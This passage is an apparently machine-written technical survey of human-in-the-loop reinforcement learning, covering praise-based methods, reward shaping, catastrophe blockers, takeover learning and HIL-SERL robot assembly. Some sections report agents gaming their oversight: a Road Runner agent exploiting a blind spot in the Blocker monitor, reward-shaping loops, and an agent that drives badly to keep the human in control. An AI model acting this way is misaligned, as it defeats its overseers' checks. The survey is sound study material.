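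The methods produce different behavior if she keeps praising the robot but with less enthusiasm. Suppose her rapid presses during the first lessons added up to a signal of 4 for each wait, so H is 4 for waiting. H is 2 for driving on, because she has praised that in similar scenes with nobody in the way. She now gives a single press, worth 1, each time the robot waits. With a step size of 0.5, TAMER lowers its prediction for waiting from 4 to 2.5 and then to 1.75. After two rounds of milder praise, the prediction for waiting is below the prediction for driving on, so the robot stops waiting.

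| What the nurse does on the next two waits | Algorithm that counts every signal as reward | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Value of waiting falls from 4 to 1, and the robot drives on | H stays at 4 | Probability of waiting stays at 71% |
| Presses +1 each time | Value falls from 4 to 1.75, and the robot drives on | H falls from 4 to 1.75, and the robot drives on | Probability rises from 71% to 80% |

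(The reward column leaves out any later rewards.) MacGlashan and colleagues produced the same effect on the TurtleBot. They used many rapid rewards to teach it to stay still near the ball, then taught it to move towards the cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they gave it one reward for this, it drove forward.

COACH has the opposite problem, since a habit can become too strong to undo. If the robot has come to drive on 99.9% of the time, the gradient is −0.001, so one press of criticism moves θ by only 0.001, compared with 0.5 at the start. The nurse would need about 1,000 presses to bring the robot back to even odds. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), Arumugam, Lee and colleagues saw COACH lock onto a single action like this in the video game Minecraft, and no amount of feedback could shift it. They suspected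 the cause was mapping complex images directly to a few actions, but the update rule alone can produce the same effect.

Deep COACH uses a neural network and rewards the policy for keeping its action probabilities close to even, so a few presses from the trainer can change which action is most likely. The agent always takes the most likely action, so its behaviour still looks steady to the trainer. Deep COACH also stores short windows of experience, each ending with a press, in a replay buffer and learns from each window many times. It adjusts for changes in how often the policy would take each action, but not for changes in how the trainer would judge that action. If the trainer praised a clumsy pass because the robot used to do worse, the stored praise keeps its old value after the robot improves.

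Two of the researchers trained Deep COACH to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 feedback signals. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but it kept stopping on patrol and sometimes permanently lost what it had learned. The trainers mostly criticised at first and then gave almost no feedback as Deep COACH improved, whereas Sophie's teachers mostly praised and gave more feedback as they went on. Sophie's teachers had no experience with the algorithm and could see little immediate effect from their feedback. Deep COACH's trainers had designed it to respond quickly, so their habits may be a poor guide to how a nurse would use it.

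Trainers also differ in what they mean by a signal. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, analysed how COACH responds to policy, reward and advantage feedback. COACH could behave suboptimally with all three, including the kind it was designed for. They proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges with each.

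### Adding praise to the task reward

TAMER and COACH discard the task reward, which seems wasteful if the engineers have a good one. The engineers could instead add the trainer's signal to it, but this risks distorting the task, as the bonus for touching the football did. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a well-known 1998 case in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal. They did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles and collected the reward on every lap.

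The hospital robot can do the same in an empty corridor. It is three moves from the door, the delivery is worth 10 points, and γ is 0.9, so driving straight there is worth 10 × 0.9² = 8.1. The nurse now adds 4 points for every move towards the door and ignores moves away from it. The direct route earns her praise three times and is worth 18.9 in total. If the robot shuttles forwards and back for ever, it earns 4 points on every second move, which is worth 4 / (1 − 0.81) = 21.1, so the best policy is to keep shuttling and never reach the door. Generous trainers make such loops more likely, because a loop adds to the robot's total whenever the praise in it outweighs the criticism.

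The loops disappear if the engineers replace the praise with *potential-based shaping*, a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ scores how promising a state is.

Let Φ be 0 at three moves from the door, 4 at two moves, 8 at one move, and 0 once the trip is over. The first move forward earns a reward of 0.9 × 4 − 0 = 3.6. Moving back earns 0.9 × 0 − 4 = −4, or −3.6 after one step of discounting, so the total reward for the round trip is 0.

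| | Drive straight to the door | Shuttle for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 8.1 | 0 |
| With 4 points for each move forward | 18.9 | 21.1 |
| With potential-based shaping | 8.1 | 0 |

The direct route also gains nothing overall, because the last move subtracts what the earlier ones earned, but the robot gets a hint on its first move and so does not have to reach the door by luck. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced well-known failures of this kind to bonuses that lack the potential-based form. The paper also proves that the form is necessary, because any other added bonus may change the best policy unless engineers can assume more about the task.

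Feedback from a live trainer seldom meets the conditions of the standard guarantee for reward shaping. Bahrpeyma stresses that this guarantee covers a potential that depends only on the state and stays fixed throughout training, but the virtual dog's trainers changed their standards within three rounds. According to his review, researchers have not yet established how fast a shaping signal can change before learning becomes unstable.

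The formula also doesn't help a nurse who wants the robot to keep its distance. Her praise can make the robot more considerate only if it changes which policy is best, and then the formula no longer prevents loops. TAMER avoids this problem by ignoring future praise, so its agent has no reason to set up a loop.

### GUIDE: ten minutes with a trainer

In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) added the trainer's signal directly to the task reward. They recruited 50 trainers who knew nothing about the algorithm or the tasks, far more than in most earlier work, which often relied on fewer than ten people, including the designers. Each trainer gave a continuous rating by moving the mouse over a window instead of pressing buttons, so every step received a score. The system assumed a fixed feedback delay of two seconds in one game and one second in the other two.

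The three games were bowling, finding treasure in a maze, and chasing a hider through a maze. The agents saw images of the game, and in the mazes they could see only the areas they had explored. They earned 10 points for finding the treasure or catching the hider and lost 1 point for every step.

GUIDE uses human feedback in two stages. First, a trainer rates the agent for up to ten minutes, and a second neural network learns to predict the ratings. The network then replaces the trainer while the agent continues training. At that point the network is a reward model like those used for chatbots, except that it learned from scores instead of comparisons. It can be just as wrong as they are about behaviour the trainer never saw.

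In the maze games, GUIDE reached a success rate up to 30% higher than the same learning algorithm without human feedback, and matched that algorithm's performance in half the training time. It scored up to 50% higher than a version of Deep TAMER that the researchers adapted to these games. Averaged over all 50 trainers, its lead over Deep TAMER was as much as 40 percentage points. In bowling, all the methods performed about equally. After only two minutes of feedback, the agents trained by GUIDE were exploring the treasure maze faster. This may explain much of the gain in that game, because an unguided agent earns no positive reward until it happens to find the treasure.

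GUIDE has no formal protection against loops. A trainer who kept the rating at its maximum of +1 would exactly cancel the penalty for each step, leaving the agent no reason to hurry. In the treasure game, a 15-second limit on each attempt capped what an agent could gain by wandering, but a robot on an eight-hour shift would have no such cap.

The experiment gives good evidence that untrained people can speed up an agent's learning with a simple rating. The evidence about the stand-in is weaker, because Zhang and colleagues showed its predictions on new runs, which doesn't establish how much of the later improvement it produced. All three games measured success at a task, so the results don't show whether such ratings would make an agent more pleasant to be around.

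### Scores that drift

A stand-in that learns to reproduce ratings will also reproduce their inconsistencies. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) reexamined the ratings from the 50 trainers and found that nearly identical clips seen at different times often received very different scores. They attribute this to rising expectations, for example when a trainer first rewards an agent for exploring and later wants it to head for the goal. Lapses of attention could produce the same pattern, but rising expectations are plausible given the virtual dog experiment, which controlled what trainers had seen before.

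They solve this by turning the scores into comparisons. Early in training, the nurse might give a clumsy pass −0.2 and a hesitant one +0.4. A week later she gives another hesitant pass −0.1 and a smooth one +0.5. A network trained to predict the scores has to reconcile +0.4 and −0.1 for the same behaviour. If it compares only passes from the same period, it learns a consistent order, with smooth above hesitant and hesitant above clumsy. A change in her standards affects both scores in a pair equally, so it cancels out.

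Pref-GUIDE converts a trainer's live ratings into preference data, so nobody has to stop and compare two clips. It compares the scores of clips within windows of ten, which cover five seconds. Each window yields 45 pairs, so the method gets more training examples from the same feedback. If two scores differ by less than 5% of the scale, it records a tie. A reward model then learns from these pairs through the Bradley-Terry formula.

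Ji and Chen tested the method on the stage after the trainer leaves, which they extended to 50 minutes in the maze games. With the 15 trainers who had scored highest on cognitive tests, agents trained on comparisons beat GUIDE in all three games. With all 50 trainers, these agents did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure game, because comparisons can correct for changing standards but not for careless ratings.

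A second version therefore combines the trainers' 50 reward models by vote. Each model votes on every pair of clips, and a final model learns from the share of votes for each clip. This version performed best with both groups of trainers. In the two maze games, it beat a reward that experts had written by hand, which Zhang and colleagues had treated as an upper limit. Using the share of votes worked better than using a simple majority, which discards information about how closely the models agree. Training a single model on everyone's ratings worked better in bowling but worse in the mazes.

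The voting version also used far more human time. Its reward for each maze game drew on a total of more than eight hours of ratings from 50 people, whereas each GUIDE agent learned from ten minutes of feedback from one person.

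## A supervisor who blocks actions or takes the wheel

Praise and criticism come too late to prevent harm, so some methods let a supervisor block the agent's actions or take over the controls.

### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person supervise a learning agent in three Atari games. The game ran slowly enough for the person to check each action before it took effect. If an action was about to cause a catastrophe, the person substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty in place of its reward. After about four and a half hours of this, a neural network called the Blocker learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for the rest of training, with the game at full speed.

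Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose events to count as catastrophes. These were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. A player can avoid all of these at the last moment, so the overseers (two of the researchers) needed no skill at the games. The researchers did not test mistakes that a supervisor would have to foresee hundreds of frames ahead.

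Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Under oversight by the person and then the Blocker, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fifty-fold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

The researchers also trained agents that received penalties for catastrophes but that nobody blocked after the first phase. These agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this happened because they forgot to avoid the forbidden zone. An agent that had mastered the game rarely encountered the zone, and its probability of entering it drifted between one in a billion and 30%, so it occasionally had to repeat the mistake to learn again to avoid the zone. The Blocker therefore has to stay on for as long as the agent keeps learning.

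In Road Runner, the agent learned to exploit a weakness in the Blocker. A player who dies at the right moment repeats the first level, where points are easier to earn, so the agent had an incentive to die. After 16 million frames, it began waiting for the Coyote in the top right corner of the screen, where an early version of the Blocker failed to detect the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 frames of training data, and the death rate fell twentyfold. An agent that over-optimises a reward model exploits the model's errors in the same way.

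Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time, C, that a task would need:

C = (time per label) × (observations per catastrophe) × (catastrophes needed)

For Pong, the time required is 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. The 166 was low because the untrained agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, that number rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of round-the-clock watching. A safer agent therefore takes longer to supervise in this way. The researchers estimated that Montezuma's Revenge would require at least a year, since agents might need 100 million frames just to reach all the rooms with dangerous ledges.

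They concluded that their version would not scale to harder tasks. Their proposed remedies included having the agent seek out catastrophes early, while someone is there to block them, and calling the supervisor only when the agent nears an unfamiliar situation.

### Why copying a good driver fails

A veto rules out one action, but a supervisor who takes control also shows the agent what to do instead, and engineers can train the agent to copy her. The simplest way is *behavioural cloning*, in which they record a person doing the task and train a network to predict what that person does in each state.

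Small errors undermine this method because they compound. Suppose all the nurse's recordings follow the middle of the corridor, and the cloned policy makes an error on one move in 1,000. The error takes the robot towards the wall, where it has no recordings to copy, so it keeps making errors for the rest of the trip. It will make an average of 4.9 bad moves over 100 moves and 18.8 over 200, so doubling the trip almost quadruples the errors. A robot that could recover straight away would average 0.1 bad moves over 100 moves and 0.2 over 200.

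In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed collecting examples from the places where the learner goes wrong. Their algorithm, DAgger (dataset aggregation), lets the robot drive while an expert labels each state it reaches with the action they would have taken. Engineers add these labels to the earlier data, retrain the policy and repeat. Errors then grow only in proportion to the length of the trip. The researchers used DAgger to teach an agent to steer in the racing game Super Tux Kart from a person's labels, and to play Super Mario Bros. from a planning program's labels.

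The planning program could easily label any state, but people find this hard. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that a driver gets no feedback from a wheel that doesn't affect the car. Some versions of DAgger make a weighted random choice at every step between the expert's action and the learner's. The driver experiences this as lag and may overcorrect, as pilots do when trying to control an unstable aircraft.

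In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), the person decides when to take over and keeps full control until handing it back. Only the person's driving enters the training data. Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road where the car had to weave between parked cars. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became unstable in later rounds as the learner got more control. In tests on a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy never collided or left the road, the DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, and the cloned policy collided once and left the road six times. These tests covered only five obstacle layouts, and the researchers treated the results as promising but not conclusive.

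The takeovers also helped show where the policy was unreliable. The learner consisted of several networks, and the researchers logged how much these disagreed each time the driver took over. They averaged the last quarter of the log to get a threshold. In simulation, the finished policy collided 12 times as often when it started from situations above the threshold as from those below it. A measure like this could help people calibrate their trust by marking situations where they should not rely on the car.

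### What it means when nobody steps in

HG-DAgger discards the data from periods when the agent acts on its own. An agent that learns only from interventions can become good at recovering from bad situations without learning to avoid them. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses data from the whole run, on the view that a supervisor who leaves the agent alone is also giving feedback.

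Their method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), learns a score Q(s, a) for each action a in state s. Lower scores are better, and a threshold B separates good enough actions from bad ones.

| Part of the trip | What EIL infers | Constraint on the score |
|---|---|---|
| The robot drives and nobody steps in | The action was good enough | Q(s, a) ≤ B |
| The robot drives, just before a takeover | The action was bad | Q(s, a) > B |
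| The supervisor drives | Her action was better than any other | Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′ |

Training penalises each broken constraint by the size of the violation. Suppose B is 0, the hospital robot drifts towards a wall, and the nurse takes over. If the drifting move has a score of −0.4, the penalty is 0.4, and training pushes the score up until it passes 0. After that, the constraint has no further effect. The algorithm only has to find the boundary between good enough and bad, which takes less data than learning the exact value of every action. EIL needs no task reward, and its Q does not predict future reward as it would in ordinary reinforcement learning, so EIL is closer to imitation.

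Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale model car that had to make a sharp right turn. The car started with very bad settings and one complete example run. The algorithm treated the last 15 steps before each takeover, about three metres of driving, as bad. The car learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples of expert control, which amounted to about one minute.

*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), a longer account, reports that EIL needed 311 expert samples to learn collision avoidance on the real car, whereas a cloned policy was still crashing after 1,680. HG-DAgger needed only 223, but it drove less smoothly because it had learned from emergency steering. Its jerkiness score was 0.0217, against 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for the human driver. A passenger would notice that difference, though the researchers did not survey passengers.

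One minute is impressive, but the task was narrow. The car practised a single corner, had a map, and chose among 64 ready-made manoeuvres. It rated them by a few features the engineers had picked, such as distance to the nearest obstacle.

How the expert supervises matters too. In simulation, Spencer and colleagues varied how readily a programmed expert stepped in. An eager expert prevented mistakes the car could have learned from, and a passive one gave it too little to learn from. In a separate racing game, where their expert often scored similar-looking situations very differently, EIL and HG-DAgger both learned quickly at first and then stopped improving.

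### Proxy values in place of a reward

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, bring takeovers back into standard reinforcement learning, but without a task reward. Their method, PVP, works as follows:

1. While the agent drives alone, the algorithm stores each move in a replay buffer.
2. When the person takes over, it stores the person's action and the action the agent would have taken in a second buffer.
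3. It trains the Q-function towards +1 for the person's action and −1 for the overridden one.
4. For every move in both buffers, it also trains Q(s, a) towards γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the Q-learning target with the reward left out.
5. It draws half of each training batch from each buffer, so that the agent's own driving doesn't swamp the takeovers as these become rare.

The agent then chooses the action with the highest Q. Suppose the nurse steers the robot left at a doorway when it was about to drive on. Steering left gets +1 and driving on gets −1. If γ is 0.9, the move that brought the robot to the doorway gets 0.9, and the move before that gets 0.81. Nobody labelled those earlier moves, but the robot now prefers routes to places where the nurse has shown it what to do.

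The fourth step can also spread credit to the wrong move. If the robot's mistake was to approach the doorway at all, that move still gets 0.9. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) add a bonus for takeovers to a task reward. They found that they had to keep the bonus out of the estimates that pass backwards, or training would reinforce the actions that led to the takeover.

PVP sets the value of the overridden action directly, instead of giving the agent a reward of +1 for the person's actions and −1 for its own overridden ones. Q-learning cannot use the −1, because its update requires the next state, and the overridden action never happened. That leaves a reward of +1 whenever the person is driving, which the agent can collect by driving so badly that the person never gives back control. When Peng and colleagues tried this, the agent learned nothing useful.

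They tested PVP mainly in driving simulators. In MetaDrive, where the car has to get through heavy traffic, a person using a keyboard controlled the car for 37% of the 40,000 training steps. The agent then reached its destination in 86% of attempts on roads it had not seen. Three other methods that learn from takeovers succeeded in 5% to 47% of attempts. The best ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which had a task reward and a million steps of practice, succeeded in 82%. It crashed about 2,760 times in training, compared with 77 for PVP. In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, PVP took 16 minutes to learn to follow a route.

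Without the fourth step, success in MetaDrive fell to 22%, so most of the benefit depends on spreading the values. Adding the task reward did not help; success was 76%. Because every run needed a person, the researchers ran these variants and the rival takeover methods only once or a few times each. The smaller gaps may therefore be chance, though the gap between 86% and 47% is probably too large to be.

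Peng and colleagues also asked five students, all with driving licences, to rate four methods from 1 to 5. *Compliance* meant that the agent behaved as the person intended, and a high stress score meant that the person felt relaxed. One of the methods, IWR, imitates people but gives extra weight to their takeovers. Another, HACO, is an earlier method that also learns values from takeovers.

| | HG-DAgger | IWR | HACO | PVP |
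|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Performance | 2.2 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| Stress (higher is better) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 4.7 |

Five people are too few to tell whether PVP and IWR differ in the stress they cause. HACO plausibly scored low because its policy includes random variation. Supervisors found it tiring to watch a car that twitched, and when the researchers added randomness to PVP, its success rate in another simulator, CARLA, fell from 73% to 20%. Random exploration is standard in reinforcement learning, but it makes an agent harder for a person to predict and therefore harder to teach. The ratings are the closest these driving studies come to measuring trust, but a student who finds a simulated car compliant would not necessarily ride in a real one.

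### Learning from a predicted path

Watching an agent and guessing what it will do next is hard work. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) reduced the guesswork by drawing the car's predicted path for the next second on the supervisor's screen. If the path ends in a crash, the supervisor can take over beforehand.

When the supervisor takes over early, the car never reaches the dangerous states, so it gets no examples from them. Cai and colleagues fill this gap with preference data. If the supervisor brakes when the agent would have driven on, the algorithm records that braking is better than driving on at each of the next four predicted states. It trains the policy directly on these pairs, as DPO does for chatbots, but without a reference policy. It also trains the policy to copy the supervisor's actions.

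With a real person supervising in MetaDrive, the agent reached a 76% success rate after 10,000 steps, which took 12 minutes. PVP reached 46% in the same number of steps. The person also had to drive less, 29% of the time instead of 49%. In the earlier study, PVP had done better than either figure with four times as many steps, so the gain is mainly in speed.

The inferred preferences are guesses, and they become less reliable the further ahead they apply. A swerve that avoids a parked car now might run the agent's car off the road if made half a second later. Performance peaked at about four predicted states and declined beyond that. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they worked only in simulation and assumed the supervisor always knows the best action and carries it out accurately.

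### Do people step in at the right moment?

All these methods read meaning into the timing of a takeover. Peng and colleagues worked out how much safety during training depends on it. The share of steps that go against the supervisor's wishes is at most

κ + εψ

where κ is the share of steps on which the agent does something wrong and she fails to step in, ψ is the share on which she is in control, and ε is her own error rate. If she drives 30% of the time and makes mistakes on 2% of steps, her mistakes add 0.6%. If she misses a bad action on 5% of steps, that adds the full 5%. Her attention can therefore matter more than her driving.

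Late takeovers also teach the agent less, as Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) found in simulation in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*. A driver who grabs the wheel just before the car hits a tree teaches the car to avoid trees, but not to stay on the road. Delays arose in their experiments even when nobody planned them. Sometimes the expert did not react in time, waited to see whether the agent would recover, or took over too late to prevent a crash.

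Zhu and colleagues ask the supervisor afterwards to estimate roughly how late each takeover was. Their algorithm compares stretches of driving that led to a takeover with stretches that did not, and learns which actions to avoid. This reduced crashes. The researchers also expect takeovers to come later as an agent improves, because supervisors start trusting it to correct itself. Over-trust would spoil the training data as well as put people at risk.

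Teegavarapu and colleagues tested more directly why people step in. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot on three handling tasks, producing about 200,000 recorded moves. The researchers trained a strong policy for each task and used its Q-function to grade every move. Relative to the best available action, the robot's current action was about as good when people took over as when they left it alone. People instead stepped in after the robot had stopped making progress for a while or had begun to lose progress.

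PVP fits this finding poorly because it puts its −1 on the action at the moment of takeover, an action that may be no worse than many the person let pass. EIL fits somewhat better because it marks a whole stretch before the takeover as bad. But the study covered handling tasks, where a stalled robot does no harm and the supervisor can wait. A driver heading for a wall has a reason to react to a single action, so the finding may not carry over to cars.

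The participants' corrections were also worse than full demonstrations by the same measure. Part of the gap may reflect different ways of doing the task, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. An algorithm that treats every correction as right would then be trained to copy two incompatible methods. *ROVE* (2026), on humanoid robots that are hard to control remotely, likewise treats takeovers as a mixture of good and bad examples.

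A supervisor also acts on what she expects the robot to do, since in real time she cannot see an action before it happens. Korkmaz and Bıyık, in *MILE*, give the probability that she steps in as

Φ(Q(her action) − Q(what she expects from the robot) − c)

where c is the effort of taking over and Φ, the cumulative normal curve, turns the result into a probability, with 0 giving 50%. Suppose c is 1 and the robot is reaching towards a glass jar at the edge of a worktop. If she expects it to break the jar, the gap in value might be 3, and she steps in with a probability of Φ(2), or 98%. With a plastic jar the gap might be 0.5, and the probability falls to 31%. The robot can make the same movement both times, so her silence over the plastic jar doesn't mean that she approves of it.

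In a study where ten people controlled a real robot arm 30–40% of the time, this model predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained on the earlier rounds. But it assumes that people can accurately predict what the robot will do, and it accounts only for the present moment, so it can't represent someone who waits to see whether the robot recovers. Drawing the predicted path on the screen, as Cai and colleagues do, should make the first assumption more likely to hold.

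Researchers can also try to standardise how the supervisor intervenes. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that the timing of takeovers significantly affected how well real robots learned, including with HIL-SERL, which combines takeovers with a task reward. The researchers wrote a procedure in which the operator completes the task for the robot in the first three to five attempts, and later demonstrates it in full if the robot fails five times in a row. They concede that people can't follow the procedure strictly. They used the same operator throughout to keep their comparisons fair, which leaves open how the methods would perform with other operators.

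*UniIntervene++* uses a second learning agent to supervise the first. The second agent decides when to step in, what to do and when to hand control back, while a person remains only as a safety backup. This spares the human supervisor hours of watching, but the second agent's takeovers are not direct evidence of what a person wanted.

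## A robot arm that learns assembly under live correction

Most of the takeover methods so far work without a task reward, and researchers tested many of them only in simulators. HIL-SERL combines takeovers with a reward for finishing the task and trains on real robot arms. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used it to teach one or two arms to fit parts into a computer motherboard, assemble an IKEA shelf, mount a car dashboard panel and thread a timing belt over its pulleys.

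### Preparing the robot

The operator first trains a neural network classifier to recognise success. Using a SpaceMouse, a knob that steers the arm in three dimensions, the operator drives the robot through the task about ten times and clicks a button when it is complete. This takes around five minutes and produces roughly 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. The classifier is usually more than 95% accurate. It gives the robot a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to decide how much reward to give for partial progress, such as a half-inserted memory card.

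The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot starts to practise. Ten times a second, it uses camera images and readings of its position, speed and contact forces to choose a movement. In the assembly tasks, a separate controller limits how hard the arm can press, so the robot can try random movements without wrecking the parts.

The operator watches the robot and takes over when it gets stuck or is heading for a position it can't recover from. As in HG-DAgger, the operator decides when to step in. Takeovers are frequent and long at first because the robot can do very little. They become shorter and rarer as it improves, and stop by the end of training.

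### Two buffers and one update

HIL-SERL keeps two replay buffers. The first starts with the demonstrations, and the second stores data collected during practice. The operator's corrections go into both, but the robot's own steps go only into the second. Each training batch takes half its examples from each buffer.

This gives human data a large influence. If the robot has practised for 20,000 steps, including 1,000 corrections, and the demonstrations contain another 2,000 steps, the first buffer holds 3,000 records and the second holds 20,000. A batch is then nearly eight times as likely to include a given correction as a given step the robot took on its own.

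The algorithm uses each batch to adjust its Q-function by reducing the loss

L = average of (Q(s, a) − [r + γ Q̄(s′, a′)])²

As in Q-learning, the target in square brackets is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. But a′ is an action that the robot's current policy would choose, not the one with the highest estimate, and Q̄ is a slowly changing copy of the Q-function. Suppose the operator nudges a memory card towards its slot. The nudge has a current Q-value of 0.5 and earns no reward, the next state is worth 0.8, and γ is 0.97. The target is therefore 0.97 × 0.8 = 0.776, and training raises the estimate towards it. The policy then shifts towards actions with a higher Q-value, with a small bonus for keeping some randomness in its choices.

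Gripper control is hard to fit into this scheme because the gripper either opens or closes, with nothing in between. HIL-SERL therefore learns a second Q-function to choose between "open", "close" and "stay", and adds a small penalty for using the gripper to discourage needless movements.

### What the arms learned

Robots trained with HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 trials of each of 12 tasks, and in all ten attempts to build the complete shelf. Policies that imitated people succeeded 49.7% of the time on average, and took 9.6 seconds per task compared with 5.4 for HIL-SERL.

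| Task | Hours of training | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Seconds, imitation | Seconds, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Clip a USB cable into place | 1.25 | 95% | 100% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Mount a dashboard panel | 2 | 41% | 100% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Pass an object between two arms | 2.5 | 79% | 100% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Thread a timing belt | 6 | 2% | 100% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
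| Flip an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 100% | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | 100% | – | – |

For ten of the tasks, the imitation policies were trained with HG-DAgger, using the same number of practice runs and a comparable number of corrections. For the pan and the Jenga tower, where live correction is difficult, they were trained by behavior cloning on 200 and 50 demonstrations, respectively. Without those two tasks, the imitation policies' average rises to 54%, so the gap does not depend on those tasks.

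A hundred successes in a row is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, which would matter on a production line. The test conditions were also narrow. For the memory card, the starting position varied by 4 centimetres and 6 degrees, and Luo and colleagues did not test the robots in unstructured surroundings. They also trained each stage of the motherboard and shelf assemblies separately and joined the stages with scripted movements, so the robots did not learn either assembly as a single long task.

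To find out whether the corrections mattered, the researchers removed them and supplied 200 demonstrations instead of 20. Success with the memory card fell to 48%, and the robot never mounted the dashboard panel. It still flipped the object in the pan every time. The extra demonstrations therefore could not replace live correction in the two tasks that required constant small adjustments. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, the robot failed at all three tasks.

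### Why the robot can outdo its teacher

A robot trained by imitation learns to copy the operator's movements, including any hesitation in a correction. HIL-SERL instead uses the corrections as data about what happens after each movement. If a different movement leads to success more reliably or sooner, it gets a higher Q-value, and the policy shifts towards it.

Discounting encourages the robot to work quickly without an explicit instruction to do so. On the memory card task, the imitator takes 83 steps on average and HIL-SERL takes 48. With γ at 0.97, a reward of 1 on the 83rd step is worth 0.08 at the start, while the same reward on the 48th step is worth 0.24, three times as much.

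The robot also practises around the route it was shown. Luo and colleagues mapped where the gripper went while the robot learned to fit the memory card. Its positions formed a funnel that narrowed towards the slot, while HG-DAgger's stayed more scattered. They then added small random changes to the robot's actions and measured how much Q varied. The variation inside the funnel grew during training, which means the robot had learned where precision matters.

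The robots also learned through practice to recover from problems. When the dashboard panel jammed, the robot lifted both arms, broke contact and tried again. When someone forced its grippers open, it picked the part up again. The researchers filmed these recoveries but did not count how often they worked.

### When a rescue misleads

Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeated long takeovers that end in success, because these make the Q-function too optimistic, especially early in training. They do not explain how, but Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a likely mechanism in *ReF-HIL* when they discuss another method, which learns from the recorded outcome of each run. If a person rescues a run after the robot makes a mistake, the success raises the estimated value of that mistake.

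Suppose the robot tilts the memory card, and the operator takes over and completes the insertion 20 steps later. That outcome gives the tilt a value of 0.97²⁰ = 0.54. If the robot could recover by itself only one time in ten, and just as quickly, the tilt's true value under the robot's own control would be about 0.05.

HIL-SERL's loss should guard against this, since it is computed from the action the robot would take next, not the one the operator took. But early in training the robot has hardly ever tried to recover from a tilted card, so the network has been trained there almost entirely on the operator's successful movements and may give similar values to the robot's clumsy ones. It helps if the operator makes a short correction and then returns control, because the robot then acts from that position itself and learns from the result. This fits the researchers' experience that policies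 improve faster when operators make specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore.

For the Jenga task, the operator made no live corrections. The robot swings a flexible whip to knock one block out of the tower, and each attempt lasts at most two seconds. The whip moves too fast for a person to steer it usefully mid-swing. Luo and colleagues gave the robot 30 expert demonstrations and left it to refine the swing. A person stayed in the loop by judging each attempt a success or a failure, and that judgment was the reward. The training run of 10,000 steps amounts to about 500 such judgments.

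### How good are the corrections?

HIL-SERL is designed on the assumption that corrections need not be perfect to be useful. The study by Teegavarapu and colleagues bears directly on this assumption because it graded the takeovers of eight people supervising a simulated robot trained with HIL-SERL. Only 51.8% to 69.9% of their corrections were better than the action the robot would have taken.

The researchers also estimated how many steps the task would take after each action, compared with the best available action. On average, the estimate was 1.9 times as many steps after an action from a demonstration and 3.2 times as many after one from a correction. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal than when the person stepped in. These results are plausible, since a demonstrator starts from a convenient position, while a person making a correction starts from wherever the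 robot went wrong.

These figures probably make people look somewhat worse than they were. The grading can mark down a different but equally good method, and participants worked from two camera views on a screen, with controls that could not rotate the gripper.

Even a clumsy correction can prevent an emergency stop. In *HiL-ResRL*, Liu, Mai and colleagues (2026) trained an arm to push a multi-pin plug into a socket that its cameras could not see properly. The arm made 15 emergency stops in an hour of training without a person, and 2 in an hour with a person supervising. It stopped when it reached a joint limit or used excessive force, and the operator could reset it before either happened. The comparison covers only one task for one hour, but the difference is large and has an obvious cause.

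### Tasks that defeat HIL-SERL

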